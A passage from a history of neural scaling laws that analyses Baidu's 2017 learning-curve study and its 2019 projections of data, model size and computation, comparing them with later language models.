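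Memory was the most frequent obstacle. Training a recurrent network requires the GPU to keep intermediate results from every step until it has computed the parameter updates, and Baidu's language models processed 80 words or 150 characters at a time. The largest networks often did not fit. Dividing the work among several GPUs could have helped, but would have required substantial changes to the software. The problem was likely to get worse. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) projected that recurrent networks would need 8 to 100 times the memory of the chips then available to reach their target accuracy.

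### What the shards held constant

Random sampling keeps the mix of topics, speakers and labelling mistakes roughly the same in every shard. A difference in error between two shards should therefore come from the amount of data, which is the effect a learning curve is meant to isolate. As in 2015, this also means the curves do not directly predict how much data from a new source would help.

Chance still affects which examples end up in a shard. Hestness and colleagues sometimes repeated training with new random seeds, but they do not describe drawing several shards of each size and averaging the results. This sampling variation matters little for a shard of a million words but could matter a great deal with one picture per class. However, below about 25 pictures per class the image networks did no better than guessing, so those points did not affect the slope.

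Using the same validation set to choose the best network and to report its error also introduces a small bias, because the best of many candidates often scores slightly better by chance. A large validation set keeps this bias small, and the translation experiments had separate test sets for evaluation.

### How the search can change the slope

A greater risk is that the search comes closer to the best possible network at some sizes than at others. Badly tuned networks at the small end make the curve start too high and look too steep, while badly tuned networks at the large end make it end too high and look too shallow.

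Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, measured the first effect, though they plotted error against network size instead of data. They trained small language models and tested them on nine tasks. On one task, answering questions about a passage, they found a slope of −0.30 when every network used settings chosen for a large one, and −0.22 when they tuned the settings for each size. On five other tasks the slope with shared settings was also steeper, though by less than the margin of error, and on the remaining three it was the same.

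Tuning every size with equal effort does not fully solve the problem, because good settings can be rarer for smaller models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with randomly chosen settings and counted how many came close to the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts would therefore have a 28% chance of finding good settings for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law with 4 settings per size. It was visible with 64 and accurate with 256.

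Many of Baidu's networks had fewer than 4 million parameters, and Hestness and colleagues do not say how many candidates they trained on each shard. Lourie and colleagues studied a later kind of network, so their counts may not apply to recurrent networks. Still, retuning for every shard was much better than the usual shortcut of tuning once. Viering and Loog recommend retuning because the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data.

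Small tuning mistakes cause the largest relative changes in the study's shallowest exponents. If poor tuning raises a model's error by 5% at the top of a 400-fold range of data, the slope between the two end points changes by log(1.05)/log(400), or about 0.008. In a line fitted to ten evenly spaced points, the change is about half as large. A change of 0.008 is less than 3% of an exponent of −0.30, but about 12% of the exponent of −0.066 that Baidu found for word-level language models.

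### Points above the line

In several domains, Hestness and colleagues found that the measured errors on the largest shards tended to lie above the power law. They said this was because large networks were harder to train well and some ran out of capacity. The training difficulty arose partly from keeping settings that had worked on smaller shards, and since a run could take up to six weeks, the lab could not try many new ones. The difficulty therefore does not necessarily conflict with the finding of Lourie and colleagues that larger models are easier to tune.

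When the word-level models drifted off the power-law line at 10% of the dataset, and the character-level models at 2%, the team took it as a sign of a problem with the training and tried more settings. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. The tuned word-level models ended up on the line or just above it, and Hestness and colleagues expected further searching to bring the rest down to it.

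Ivgi and colleagues later found something similar. Some of their training runs had stopped automatically because they seemed to have finished, but the loss was higher than the researchers predicted from the other sizes. When they let these runs continue, the loss fell to the predicted value. They concluded that training "until convergence" is not well defined, because it depends on how long one waits for an improvement.

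This method is somewhat circular. Points above the line get extra tuning and points on it do not, so the procedure favours straight lines. It cannot produce a falsely low error, however, because a real network must achieve that error on the validation set. If tuning brings a point down to the line, that is good evidence that the drift was a training problem. If it does not, the researchers may not have searched enough, or the curve may really be flattening towards a floor. This ambiguity qualifies Diamos's remark that the group could not break the pattern, because the researchers could attribute points that did not fit to inadequate tuning.

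Comparing the power law with other formulas would have helped to separate these possibilities. Viering and Loog criticise the study for testing no other curve shapes and for not analysing how well the power law fitted. The second criticism is slightly too strong, since Hestness and colleagues did report the fitting error for the two fixed-size translation curves. But they do not explain how they fitted their lines. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), notes this omission and finds that only 28 of the 51 scaling papers it covers describe their curve fitting.

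## December 2017: How error fell with data in translation, language, vision and speech

In December 2017, Baidu reported that error in all four domains fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes as the training data grew. The slopes differed greatly, but all were shallower than the −0.5 or −1 of classical theory. Hestness and colleagues gave the usual range as −0.07 to −0.35.

The table lists the data exponents (β), all from composite curves. The last two columns follow from β. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^β, and halving the error takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much data.

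| Task and network | Error measure | Exponent | Error cut per doubling of data | Data needed to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, LSTM with attention | Wrong word pieces | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Words, LSTM | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |
| Words, recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | −0.070 | 4.7% | 20,000 times |
| Characters, recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
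| Images, ResNet | Wrong first guess | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Images, ResNet | Right answer not in first five guesses | −0.488 | 29% | 4 times |
| Images, ResNet | Cross-entropy | −0.350 | 22% | 7 times |
| Speech, Deep Speech 2 | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Speech, attention model | Wrong characters | −0.296 | 19% | 10 times |

Images and speech come fairly close to the fourfold increase in data that an exponent of −0.5 would require to halve error, while language needs far more. The largest multiples are rough because they are very sensitive to the exponent. For example, the exponents in the two word-model rows differ by 0.004, but the data requirements differ by almost a factor of two.

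A better network design also saves more data when the slope is shallow. Suppose a new design lowers the error by 10% at every amount of data. Without it, a team would need 1.4 times as much data to get the same improvement in image classification, 2.3 times as much in translation, and nearly five times as much in word prediction.

### Translation

Hestness and colleagues began with German-to-English translation, where they tried to match the assumptions of theory as closely as they could. Amari and colleagues had calculated the classification error of a machine of fixed size, so the Baidu team at first kept the network's size fixed and measured the share of word pieces it got wrong. A word piece is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, and the system used about 36,500 of them across the two languages.

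The network consisted mainly of long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which are recurrent layers with gates that control what the network keeps from one step to the next. An encoder read the German sentence in both directions. A decoder then produced the English sentence one word piece at a time, using an attention mechanism to weight the parts of the German sentence by their relevance to the next piece. The training data came from the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT'16) and had about 130 million word pieces in each language.

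The two fixed-size curves followed a power law plus a constant, as theory predicted, but with exponents of −0.360 and −0.300 instead of −0.5. Hestness and colleagues named two conditions they could not control, which might account for part of the gap. Real text may not have the distribution that the theory assumes, and the network family may not contain a correct model of translation. The gap may also not occur in every setting. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted curves of the same form to small language models of fixed size and found exponents close to −0.5, though they measured cross-entropy.

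The composite exponent of −0.128 is partly a projection, since the points for the largest shards lay above the line. In their 2019 follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness and colleagues put the best error on the full dataset at 28% of word pieces. At this slope, halving that error to 14% would require about a billion translated sentence pairs instead of 4.5 million.

### Words and characters

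Baidu's word models predicted the next word of a text from a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words in the Billion Word dataset, and treated all rarer words as the same "unknown" word. Hestness and colleagues compared a two-layer LSTM, a four-layer LSTM and a recurrent highway network. The recurrent highway network had only one recurrent layer but passed its state through five stages of computation at every step.

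According to the paper's main text, all three curves had exponents within 1% of −0.0656. The −0.070 for the highway network in the table above comes from the appendix, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The four-layer LSTM had a loss about 1.5% higher than the two-layer one but improved at the same relative rate.

The character models were highway networks with ten stages per step, and they predicted each character from a set of 98 letters, digits and symbols. Hestness and colleagues trained them with each of two optimizers, the procedures that turn errors into parameter updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same learning rate to every parameter, while Adam adapts it for each one. The exponents were −0.0936 with SGD and −0.0954 with Adam. Adam's loss was about 5% lower throughout, and SGD would need about 1.7 times as much data to match it.

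### The floor under language

Probably no amount of text would be enough to halve the loss of a word model, although the exponent of −0.066 implies that 36,000 times as much would do it. In the 2019 follow-up, the best loss on the full dataset was 3.37 nats per word. A nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 29. Halving the loss would raise this to 1 in 5, and text is probably not that predictable.

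There are two useful estimates of how predictable words are. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) gives 3.46 bits per word, or 2.4 nats, for the uncertainty that remains in the Billion Word text given the previous three words. The true floor is lower, because a model can read further back than three words. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of recent, much stronger public models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. At the Billion Word dataset's average of about five bytes per word, this is about 2.1 nats per word. The conversion is rough, because the two estimates concern different texts and Baidu's models merged all rare words into one.

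Half of 3.37 is 1.69 nats, well below 2.1. The straight line would reach 2.1 nats with about 1,300 times as much data, so the curve has to bend before then. The 36,000-fold figure therefore shows how shallow the slope was but cannot serve as a forecast. Halving the loss is just about possible for character models. The follow-up gives 1.30 bits per character as the best loss of the time. The best model measured in the 2026 study, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reaches 0.638 bits per byte, which is nearly the same as bits per character because almost every character in English text is one byte.

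If the loss has a floor, −0.066 also understates how fast the models reduced the loss above it. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that fits without a floor can easily make exponents look less than half as steep as they are. This may have happened with Baidu's word-model curve. The intercept and exponent in the follow-up imply a loss of about 5.3 nats on the smallest shard and 3.6 on the largest. A curve through the same two points with a floor of 2.1 nats has an exponent of −0.13, twice as steep, yet stays within about 2% of the straight line between them. So does a curve on which every doubling of the data removes the same number of nats. The loss fell by only a third over a 400-fold range of data, and many smooth curves look straight over so small a change. Hestness and colleagues did not report how closely their word-model points followed the line.

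These curves differ little within the measured range but very widely beyond it. The follow-up sets a target of 2.48 nats per word because that is close to older estimates of the entropy of English. The straight line reaches the target with about 100 times as much data, while the curve with a floor of 2.1 nats reaches it only with more than 10,000 times as much.

A floor could also explain part of the difference between the word and character slopes. Hestness and colleagues took the steeper character slope to mean that models learn the relationships between characters from fewer additional examples. But they measured the character curves on 0.01% to 4% of the dataset and the word curves on 0.1% to 40%, and a curve with a floor is steeper at the small-data end. Extending the floored word curve over the character models' range changes its slope from −0.066 to about −0.075, a third of the way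 to the character slope of −0.094.

### Images

For the image experiments, Hestness and colleagues trained ResNets on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. In a ResNet, most blocks of layers have a shortcut that carries the block's input past it to the next block. They varied the depth from 10 to 200 layers and the number of filters per layer, which gave networks of 89,000 to 121 million parameters.

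With fewer than about 25 pictures per class, the networks did little better than guessing, which among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time and has a cross-entropy of 6.9 nats. From about 25 pictures per class up to the largest shard, which had 800, error followed a power law. The exponents for images thus come from a 32-fold range of data, much narrower than the range for words. Error changed far more over that range, however. With an exponent of −0.309, the share of wrong first guesses falls by two thirds.

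The five-guess error has a much steeper slope, −0.488, partly because it falls further over the same range of data. Both error rates start near 100%, where the network is only guessing, but the five-guess error ends much lower. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained a 101-layer ResNet on all of ImageNet. Its first guess was wrong for 22.5% of pictures, and all of its first five guesses were wrong for 6.1%. The exponent of −0.488 is therefore not evidence that the networks had come close to the theoretical −0.5.

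Cross-entropy gives a fairer comparison between domains, because Baidu used it for both images and language. The exponent was −0.350 for images and about −0.07 for words. Some of that difference probably comes from the floor, which is higher for words because many different words can follow the same sentence opening, while most pictures have one correct label. But with a floor included, the exponent for words was still only −0.13, so the floor is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

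### Power law or logarithm

Five months earlier, Sun and colleagues, most of them at Google, had published a study of images and data that described a different curve. They wrote that performance "increases logarithmically" with the amount of training data, meaning that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points to the score. Hestness and colleagues called this conclusion curious, since their own error rates followed a power law.

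The two studies measured different things. Baidu's paper says the logarithmic claim is about image classification, but Sun and colleagues based it on two other tasks, finding objects in a picture and marking which pixels belong to them. They trained a ResNet on 10, 30, 100 or 300 million pictures from JFT-300M, an internal Google collection in which about 20% of the labels are wrong, and then trained it further on a much smaller dataset for the task itself. Only the number of JFT-300M pictures varied, so the curve shows how much training on more general pictures helps with a related task when that task's own training data stay the same.

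A logarithmic formula and a power law are also almost impossible to tell apart on these results, as they were on Banko and Brill's "log-linear" curves. On a standard object-detection test, the score was 31.9 out of 100 after training on 30 million pictures and 36.8 after 300 million. A logarithmic curve for the score fits these two points, and so does a power law for the error (100 minus the score) with an exponent of about −0.03. The curves differ by 0.05 points at 100 million pictures and by about 0.1 at 10 million. Even with a thousand times as many pictures as Google had, they would be only about two points apart.

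The Google curve was probably too shallow as well. Gupta (2017), in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, explained that the team had kept training settings developed for about a million pictures and considered the results an underestimate of what more data could do. The team could not search thoroughly for better settings because four passes through the 300 million pictures took two months on 50 GPUs. It also used a network of the same size for every amount of data. In a separate test, replacing ImageNet with the 300 million pictures helped a larger network more, raising the detection score by 3 points for a 152-layer network but by less than 2 for a 50-layer one. Baidu had searched for a suitable network size for every shard, which makes its image curve better evidence about how error falls with data.

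### Speech

For speech, Hestness and colleagues compared two networks that produce text in different ways. Deep Speech 2, here with two convolutional and four recurrent layers, used CTC training, which treats the outputs at different moments as independent of one another given the audio. The attention model worked more like the translation network, predicting one character at a time based partly on the characters it had already produced. Both trained on shards of the same 11,940-hour collection, and their exponents were −0.299 and −0.296, respectively.

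At this slope, ten times as much speech data halves the error. In 2015 the lab had found that a tenfold increase cut word error by about 40%. The earlier sweep used only one network size, which could explain its slower improvement. But the 2017 runs differed in other ways too, such as counting wrong characters instead of wrong words, so one cannot attribute the change to network size alone.

Choosing a new model size for each shard did not entirely remove the bend, and the error of Deep Speech 2 still drifted above the power law on the largest shards. Large attention models were easier to train on large datasets, which supports the view of Hestness and colleagues that the drift was a training problem. If it had come from a minimum error set by the task, for example by inaudible words or faulty transcripts, it should have affected both designs.

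### Three regions of a learning curve

Hestness and colleagues divide a typical learning curve into a small-data region, a power-law region and an irreducible-error region. Only the power-law region appeared clearly in all four domains. The small-data region appeared only in the image experiments, probably because they went down to a single picture per class. The smallest word shard already had nearly a million words, enough for a model to learn at least which words are common.

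Baidu's researchers did not observe the irreducible-error region on any real task. The small speech networks that stopped improving at about 170 and 860 hours of audio had reached the limits of their size, since larger networks made fewer errors with the same audio. To check whether a model has reached the irreducible error, Hestness and colleagues suggest comparing it with people. If people make fewer errors than the best model given the same information, the model has not reached it.

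A learning curve that starts flat may reflect a fault in the training rather than a shortage of data. The team found that networks with badly chosen starting values or training settings sometimes did no better than guessing, even on datasets large enough to be in the power-law region.

Dividing the curves sharply into regions is a simplification, because an error floor can reduce the slope long before a curve looks flat. The exponents in the table may therefore all be somewhat too small in magnitude, and those for language are probably the furthest off.

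### Does a better design change the slope?

The paper's strongest claim is that within one domain, a different architecture or optimizer moves the learning curve up or down but does not change its slope. In the announcement that ETF Trends republished, Baidu's researchers called this their most surprising finding. They state it with varying confidence in the paper. In the abstract, they write that improvements to a model "do not appear to affect" the exponent. In the discussion, they say only that such improvements might not improve it, and in the conclusion they make the claim without qualification.

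The claim matters because curves with the same slope never cross. The best design on a small dataset would also be the best on a large one, so a lab could compare designs on small shards, with less computation, before training the best one on the full dataset. Hestness and colleagues proposed this, provided that the small dataset is already in the power-law region. Earlier curves had crossed, however, at Bell Labs, in Banko and Brill's experiments and in the comparison of the first Deep Speech with a conventional recogniser.

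The evidence for a fixed slope consists of very few comparisons:

| Domain | What differed | Exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Two-layer LSTM, four-layer LSTM, highway network | −0.0656 ± 1% in the text; −0.066 and −0.070 in the appendix |
| Characters | SGD or Adam | −0.0936 and −0.0954 |
| Speech | Deep Speech 2 or attention model | −0.299 and −0.296 |
| Translation | With or without dropout | "Similar", without figures |

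The experiments varied the architecture in two domains and the optimizer in one. The image experiments provide no evidence for the claim, because they used only ResNets, all trained with the same optimizer. The other comparisons used only recurrent networks, not transformers, the design that later large language models use.

Each comparison is more convincing the less the slopes differ relative to the shift between the curves. The optimizers give the clearest result. Adam lowered the loss by about 5%, and the difference in slope would change that advantage by only about one percentage point over the 400-fold range of data. The word models are less clear. If the appendix is right about the highway network, its loss would fall by nearly 3% relative to the LSTM's over the measured range, which is more than the 1.5% gap between the two LSTMs that Hestness and colleagues treat as a real shift.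 Over a further millionfold increase in data, the same difference in slope would amount to another 6%.

In speech, the two designs' exponents agree only over the part of the curve before Deep Speech 2 drifts upward. A line fitted through all the points would have given Deep Speech 2 the shallower slope. The two designs share an exponent only if better tuning would have removed the drift, which nobody showed.

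The choice of networks may also have favoured equal slopes. Baidu started from designs that had recently set records on large datasets. A design whose error fell unusually slowly with data would not have set such a record, so it would not have been in the comparison. The results therefore support the claim that good designs of the same period had similar slopes more strongly than the claim that no design can change the slope. Hestness and colleagues wrote only that they had yet to find anything that affected the slope, and they suggested looking at changes to the data, such as filtering out poor examples or generating new ones. From 2020 on, other researchers tested many more designs to see whether any changed the slope.

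### Where the slope could come from

If the slope does not depend on the network, it presumably depends on the task. Hestness and colleagues suspected this but had no theory that could predict it. The first such theory for language came in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which calculated the slope from two measurable properties of text.

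Their argument starts from the distance between words. Words that are close together in a text are strongly related, and the relation weakens with distance. Suppose that its strength at a distance of n words falls as n^(−b). A model has to detect this relation in its training data, where chance produces spurious relations with a strength of about 1/√P in a text of P words. (The theory counts tokens, which can be words or parts of words.) The model can therefore use context only up to the distance n* at which the real relation is as weak as the noise:

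n*^(−b) = 1/√P, so n* = P^(1/(2b))

More context makes the next word easier to predict. If the uncertainty above the floor falls as n^(−h) when a model knows the previous n words, then a model that can use n* words has

loss above the floor ∝ P^(−h/(2b))

The loss above the floor falls as a power law in the amount of data. For example, if b is 1 and h is 0.3, a hundred times as much text lets the model use ten times as much context. That cuts the loss above the floor by a factor of 10^0.3, or roughly in half, so the power law's exponent is −0.15.

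Cagnetta and colleagues measured an h of about 0.33 in simple machine-written stories and 0.27 in Wikipedia articles. They then trained two transformer designs on different amounts of each text, and the slopes agreed well with the formula. The prediction covers only the loss above the floor, so it is not directly comparable with Baidu's −0.066.

Neither b nor h depends on the network, which would explain why different networks have the same slope. But the derivation assumes that a model quickly learns nearly everything within the distance it can use. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this of deep networks such as transformers, but not of shallow networks or of models that only count short sequences of words. If they are right, Baidu's deep recurrent networks could well have shared an exponent, but there would be no reason to expect the same of the much simpler methods that Banko and Brill tested.

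## 2017–2019: How large a model the data called for, and what that implied for computing

Baidu's search for the best network on each shard also showed how many parameters that network had. Plotted against the amount of data on logarithmic axes, the parameter counts again fell close to a straight line:

parameters = σ × n^β_p

Here n is the number of training examples, σ is a constant and β_p is the size exponent. Every size exponent that Hestness and colleagues reported was below 1, so the best network grew more slowly than the training set.

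### The size exponents

The last column follows from the exponent: ten times the data calls for 10^β_p times the parameters.

| Network | Size exponent | Parameters for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Words, two-layer LSTM and highway network | 0.69 | 4.9 times |
| Words, four-layer LSTM | 0.78 | 6.0 times |
| Characters, highway network with SGD | 0.78 | 6.0 times |
| Characters, highway network with Adam | 0.92 | 8.3 times |
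| Images, ResNet | 0.573 | 3.7 times |

Hestness and colleagues had expected the required model size to grow as the amount of data raised to a power between 0.5 and 1. An exponent above 1 would make little sense, because a network that grows faster than its data could simply store the examples. The lower limit comes from a theoretical result that a deep network with p parameters in l layers can fit at most about l × p × log(p) examples. A generous upper bound on that number is p², so fitting n examples takes at least about √n parameters. The Baidu team estimated an exponent of 0.72 for two of Banko and Brill's much simpler learners, which is also within the expected range.

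The size exponent depended on the model's design and optimizer, while the slope of the learning curve supposedly did not. Doubling the LSTM's depth raised the exponent from 0.69 to 0.78. The character models needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters with Adam as with SGD, but their loss was about 5% lower. The required size of the ResNets grew most slowly with more data, but they needed at least 3.4 million parameters even on the smallest shards.

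These exponents are less certain than the data exponents. In *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos found that once a network was large enough, making it larger hardly changed its validation loss. The minimum that defines the "best" size is therefore shallow, and small chance variations in training can move it a long way. The evidence for speech was weaker still. Hestness and colleagues had tried too few sizes and gave no size exponent for it in 2017, but their 2019 paper lists one of 0.54. The two small Deep Speech 2 networks that levelled off at 170 and 860 hours would suggest about 0.78, though the amount of data at which a network levels off is not quite the amount for which it is the best size.

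### From data to computation

The 2017 paper has no formula for training computation, but its exponents imply one. Suppose that the computation C for a training run is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. Hestness and colleagues later confirmed the first half of this, finding that the arithmetic per example grew in proportion to the parameters once a network had more than 30 to 100 million of them. The second half holds if every run makes the same number of passes over its data. For the two-layer word models, then,

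C ∝ n^0.69 × n = n^1.69

Ten times the data calls for 4.9 times the parameters and 49 times the computation, and the loss falls by 14%.

Solving the same relation for n shows how data and model size grow with computation:

n ∝ C^(1/1.69) = C^0.59

parameters ∝ C^(0.69/1.69) = C^0.41

The loss then falls as C^−0.039. The table gives the same calculation for the other networks.

| Network | Data for ten times the computation | Parameters | Cut in error |
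|---|---|---|---|
| Words, two-layer LSTM | 3.9 times | 2.6 times | 9% |
| Words, four-layer LSTM | 3.6 times | 2.7 times | 8% |
| Characters, SGD | 3.6 times | 2.7 times | 11% |
| Characters, Adam | 3.3 times | 3.0 times | 11% |
| Images, ResNet (first guess) | 4.3 times | 2.3 times | 36% |

Data grow faster than parameters in every row. In OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by contrast, parameters grow faster, and in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the two grow equally.

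If an Adam-trained character model needs 8 to 11 times as many parameters as one trained with SGD, each pass over the same data takes 8 to 11 times the computation. Using that much computation to train a larger network on more data with SGD would cut the loss by 10% to 12%, about twice the reduction Adam achieved. On these figures, SGD is the better choice for a lab limited by computation, though Adam still suits one limited by data. The comparison is rough, because a smaller Adam-trained network might have done nearly as well and Adam also needed fewer updates.

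Baidu's exponents give the best network size for a fixed amount of data, not for a fixed amount of computation. Making the network slightly smaller than that size barely raises the error, and the computation saved can be used to train on more data, which lowers the error. As long as the number of passes over the data stays the same, the best network for a fixed amount of computation is therefore always somewhat smaller than the one given by Baidu's curve.

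### Fewer steps for larger networks

In practice the number of passes did not stay the same. Ardalani and colleagues trained word, character and speech networks of many sizes and counted the steps, or parameter updates, that each took to come within 1% of its lowest validation loss. Larger networks took fewer. The counts roughly followed

steps ≈ a × n^k₁ / p^k₂ + b

where n is the amount of data, p is the number of parameters and the other letters are constants. They describe the relation as linear in the data and reciprocal in model size, which makes both exponents about 1. The computation per step is proportional to p, so if b is negligible, p cancels:

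total computation ∝ (n / p) × p = n

Ten times the data would then take ten times the computation instead of 49 times. Hestness made a similar point in the 2018 talk. According to its abstract, training time stays roughly constant as models grow.

Ardalani and colleagues saw the saving level off beyond a certain size, and a network has to process each example at least once to learn from it. Their experiments used at most a tenth of the available data, little enough for the networks to make many passes. They also kept the learning rate the same at every size, which may have suited the larger networks better. Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) found the same basic effect in transformers, where larger models converged in so many fewer steps that they usually needed less computation overall. But the language models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained went through less than one full pass of their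 text, so they had no repeated passes to save. For training on that scale, the factor of 49 is the better guide to what Baidu's exponents imply.

### Advice for engineers

Comparing designs on a small dataset, as Hestness and colleagues recommended, cuts computation by a much larger factor than it cuts data. For word models, a trial on a tenth of the data takes about 1/49 of the computation, and one on a hundredth takes about 1/2,400. However, the team had no method for determining whether a small dataset was large enough to be on the straight part of the learning curve. Designs with parallel learning curves can also differ in how quickly their parameter counts must grow with the data. The two-layer and four-layer LSTMs had parallel curves, but over a hundredfold increase in data, the four-layer model's parameter count would grow about 1.5 times as much as the two-layer model's. A small trial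 would not reveal this difference.

The curves could also help a team set an accuracy target and identify what kept it from reaching that target. Hestness and colleagues distinguished three obstacles: too little data, too slow a computer, and irreducible error. Cutting the error by 10% takes about 15 times the computation in word prediction but only 1.7 times in image classification. If the target is below the irreducible error, more data and computation won't help, and the team needs inputs that carry more information.

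The Baidu researchers also advised other engineers to treat points above the power-law line as a sign of a fault in the settings, the network or the data, as they had done with their own language models.

Chip designers could use the curves to estimate how much extra computation would offset a loss of accuracy. Low-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in fewer bits, speeds up training but can make the model less accurate. Sparse networks, which leave out many of the connections, can also reduce accuracy. Hestness and colleagues thought that losses of up to 20% might be easy to recover by using the extra speed to train larger models on more data. Their own exponents make that doubtful for language. A word model needs about 110 times the computation to offset a 20% higher error, and nearly 30% more computation to recover a loss of even 1%. An image classifier needs about 2.5 times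 the computation to offset a 20% higher error, which a faster number format could plausibly supply.

By the same arithmetic, doubling the computation lowers the image error by about 13% and the word-prediction loss by under 3%, so image classification gains more from a faster chip.

The following year, Baidu tried low precision more cautiously in its own language models. In *Language Modeling at Scale*, Patwary, Chabbi and colleagues (2018) used 16-bit numbers only for the updates that GPUs sent one another, which halved the traffic. They rescaled the numbers to avoid losing accuracy. After one pass through the training data, the word model's perplexity was 84.1 with 16-bit updates and 84.7 without them.

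Patwary and colleagues got most of their speedup by taking advantage of how often words repeat in text. A word model keeps a table with a row of numbers for every word in its vocabulary, and at each training step the GPUs have to share their changes to that table. Existing software sent one row for every word of text processed, even if "the" appeared thousands of times. The new method combined the changes to each distinct word before sharing them. With 24 GPUs, this and their other techniques cut memory use by a factor of 8.6. They could also use 64 GPUs, while the old method ran out of memory at 32.

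The largest run trained a model on 34 billion Chinese characters from Tieba, Baidu's discussion forum, in 34 hours on 192 GPUs. It reached a perplexity of 11.1, down from 17.1 in a run with 1/32 of the data and 1/32 of the GPUs. The paper calls this a 35% improvement in accuracy, but cross-entropy fell by only 15%, and the larger run took 40 times the GPU time. The stated goal was to train on trillions of words.

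### Projections for 2019

Hestness and colleagues presented *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* in February 2019 at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming. The paper extrapolated the 2017 curves to accuracies valuable in products and estimated the data, parameters and machine time needed to reach them. The researchers chose these targets by asking deep-learning experts and consulting estimates of the irreducible error. For the two language models, they relied on Claude Shannon's 1951 study of how predictable English is.

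| Task | Best error then | Target | Growth in data | Growth in parameters | Projected parameters | One pass on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 3.37 nats | 2.48 nats | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion | 84 years |
| Characters | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
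| Speech | 9.5% | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 727 million | 93 days |
| Images | 19.4% | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 732 million | 84 days |

The times assume a chip like Nvidia's V100 with unlimited memory, running at 80% of its peak speed. Speech and images looked manageable, since about a hundred chips could complete one pass through the data in a day. Google already had 300 million noisily labelled pictures, nearly three times the 103 million projected for images. Language needed far more computation because its shallow learning curves require much more data, and the network then has to grow to match. For character-level language models, the growth in data and network size together multiplies the computation per pass by about 440,000.

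Small differences in the exponents change these figures a lot. The character projection uses a size exponent of 0.89, close to the value for Adam. With SGD's 0.78, the network would grow 214 times instead of 456. For speech, the paper projects 33 times the data, but its printed exponent and target imply about 20 times, and it does not explain the difference. All five projections also assume that error keeps falling along a straight line with no floor, which is riskiest for language.

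Hestness and colleagues then worked out what it would take to train the projected word model at one pass a week. A more economical LSTM design cut the time for a pass from 84 years to about seven and a half, but a more realistic model of how chips move data raised it to more than eleven. Spreading each batch over 1,024 chips reduced it to 6.2 days, but each chip would have needed 126 GB of memory, and the chip they assumed had 32. So they used 512 groups of four chips, divided the network's layers among the four, and split the table of words into three pieces to even out the load. This arrangement fits in memory and takes 7.2 days a pass on 2,048 chips, but uses only 14.5% of their arithmetic capacity.

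### What was later built

The paper predicted that models would "easily reach into the 100s of billions of parameters", and this happened within about a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, more than the largest projection. It trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.2 trillion characters at roughly four characters per token, which is a third of the projected 3.4 trillion. DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) passed the data projection with 1.4 trillion tokens, but had only 70 billion parameters. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, eleven times the projection for characters, although it uses only some of them for each token.

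Computation grew even more. The 9,600 years for one pass of the character model amount to about 4 × 10^24 operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, some 130 times as many.

The target of 0.70 bits per character took less computation to reach than projected. Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.691 bits per byte on web text for DeepMind's Gopher and 0.667 for Chinchilla, both slightly better than the target. Each model took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, around a seventh of the projection. The comparison is not exact, since the test texts differ and Baidu's character models never had more than 150 characters of context. Gopher and Chinchilla are transformers, whereas Baidu had projected from recurrent networks. Hestness and colleagues had warned that changes in design were hard to foresee.

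The switch to transformers also made obsolete the paper's main recommendation to chip designers, which was to pay more attention to recurrent networks. Its argument for more memory held up better. Even at one byte per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs 1,600 GB, fifty times the capacity of the chip in the 2019 projections.

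## 2014–2019: How people and ideas moved from Baidu to OpenAI

Dario Amodei worked on Baidu's speech recogniser before leading the OpenAI project that produced GPT-3, which exceeded the largest parameter count in Baidu's 2019 projections. Greg Diamos, who ran the Baidu lab's later scaling research, says OpenAI got its scaling laws from Baidu, but the dates and author lists support only part of his account. Amodei left Baidu about two years before the four-domain study of 2017 came out, and he is not among its nine authors. He took with him an informal conviction that speech recognisers kept improving as they grew, while colleagues who stayed made the formal measurements in other domains.

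### Amodei's year at Baidu

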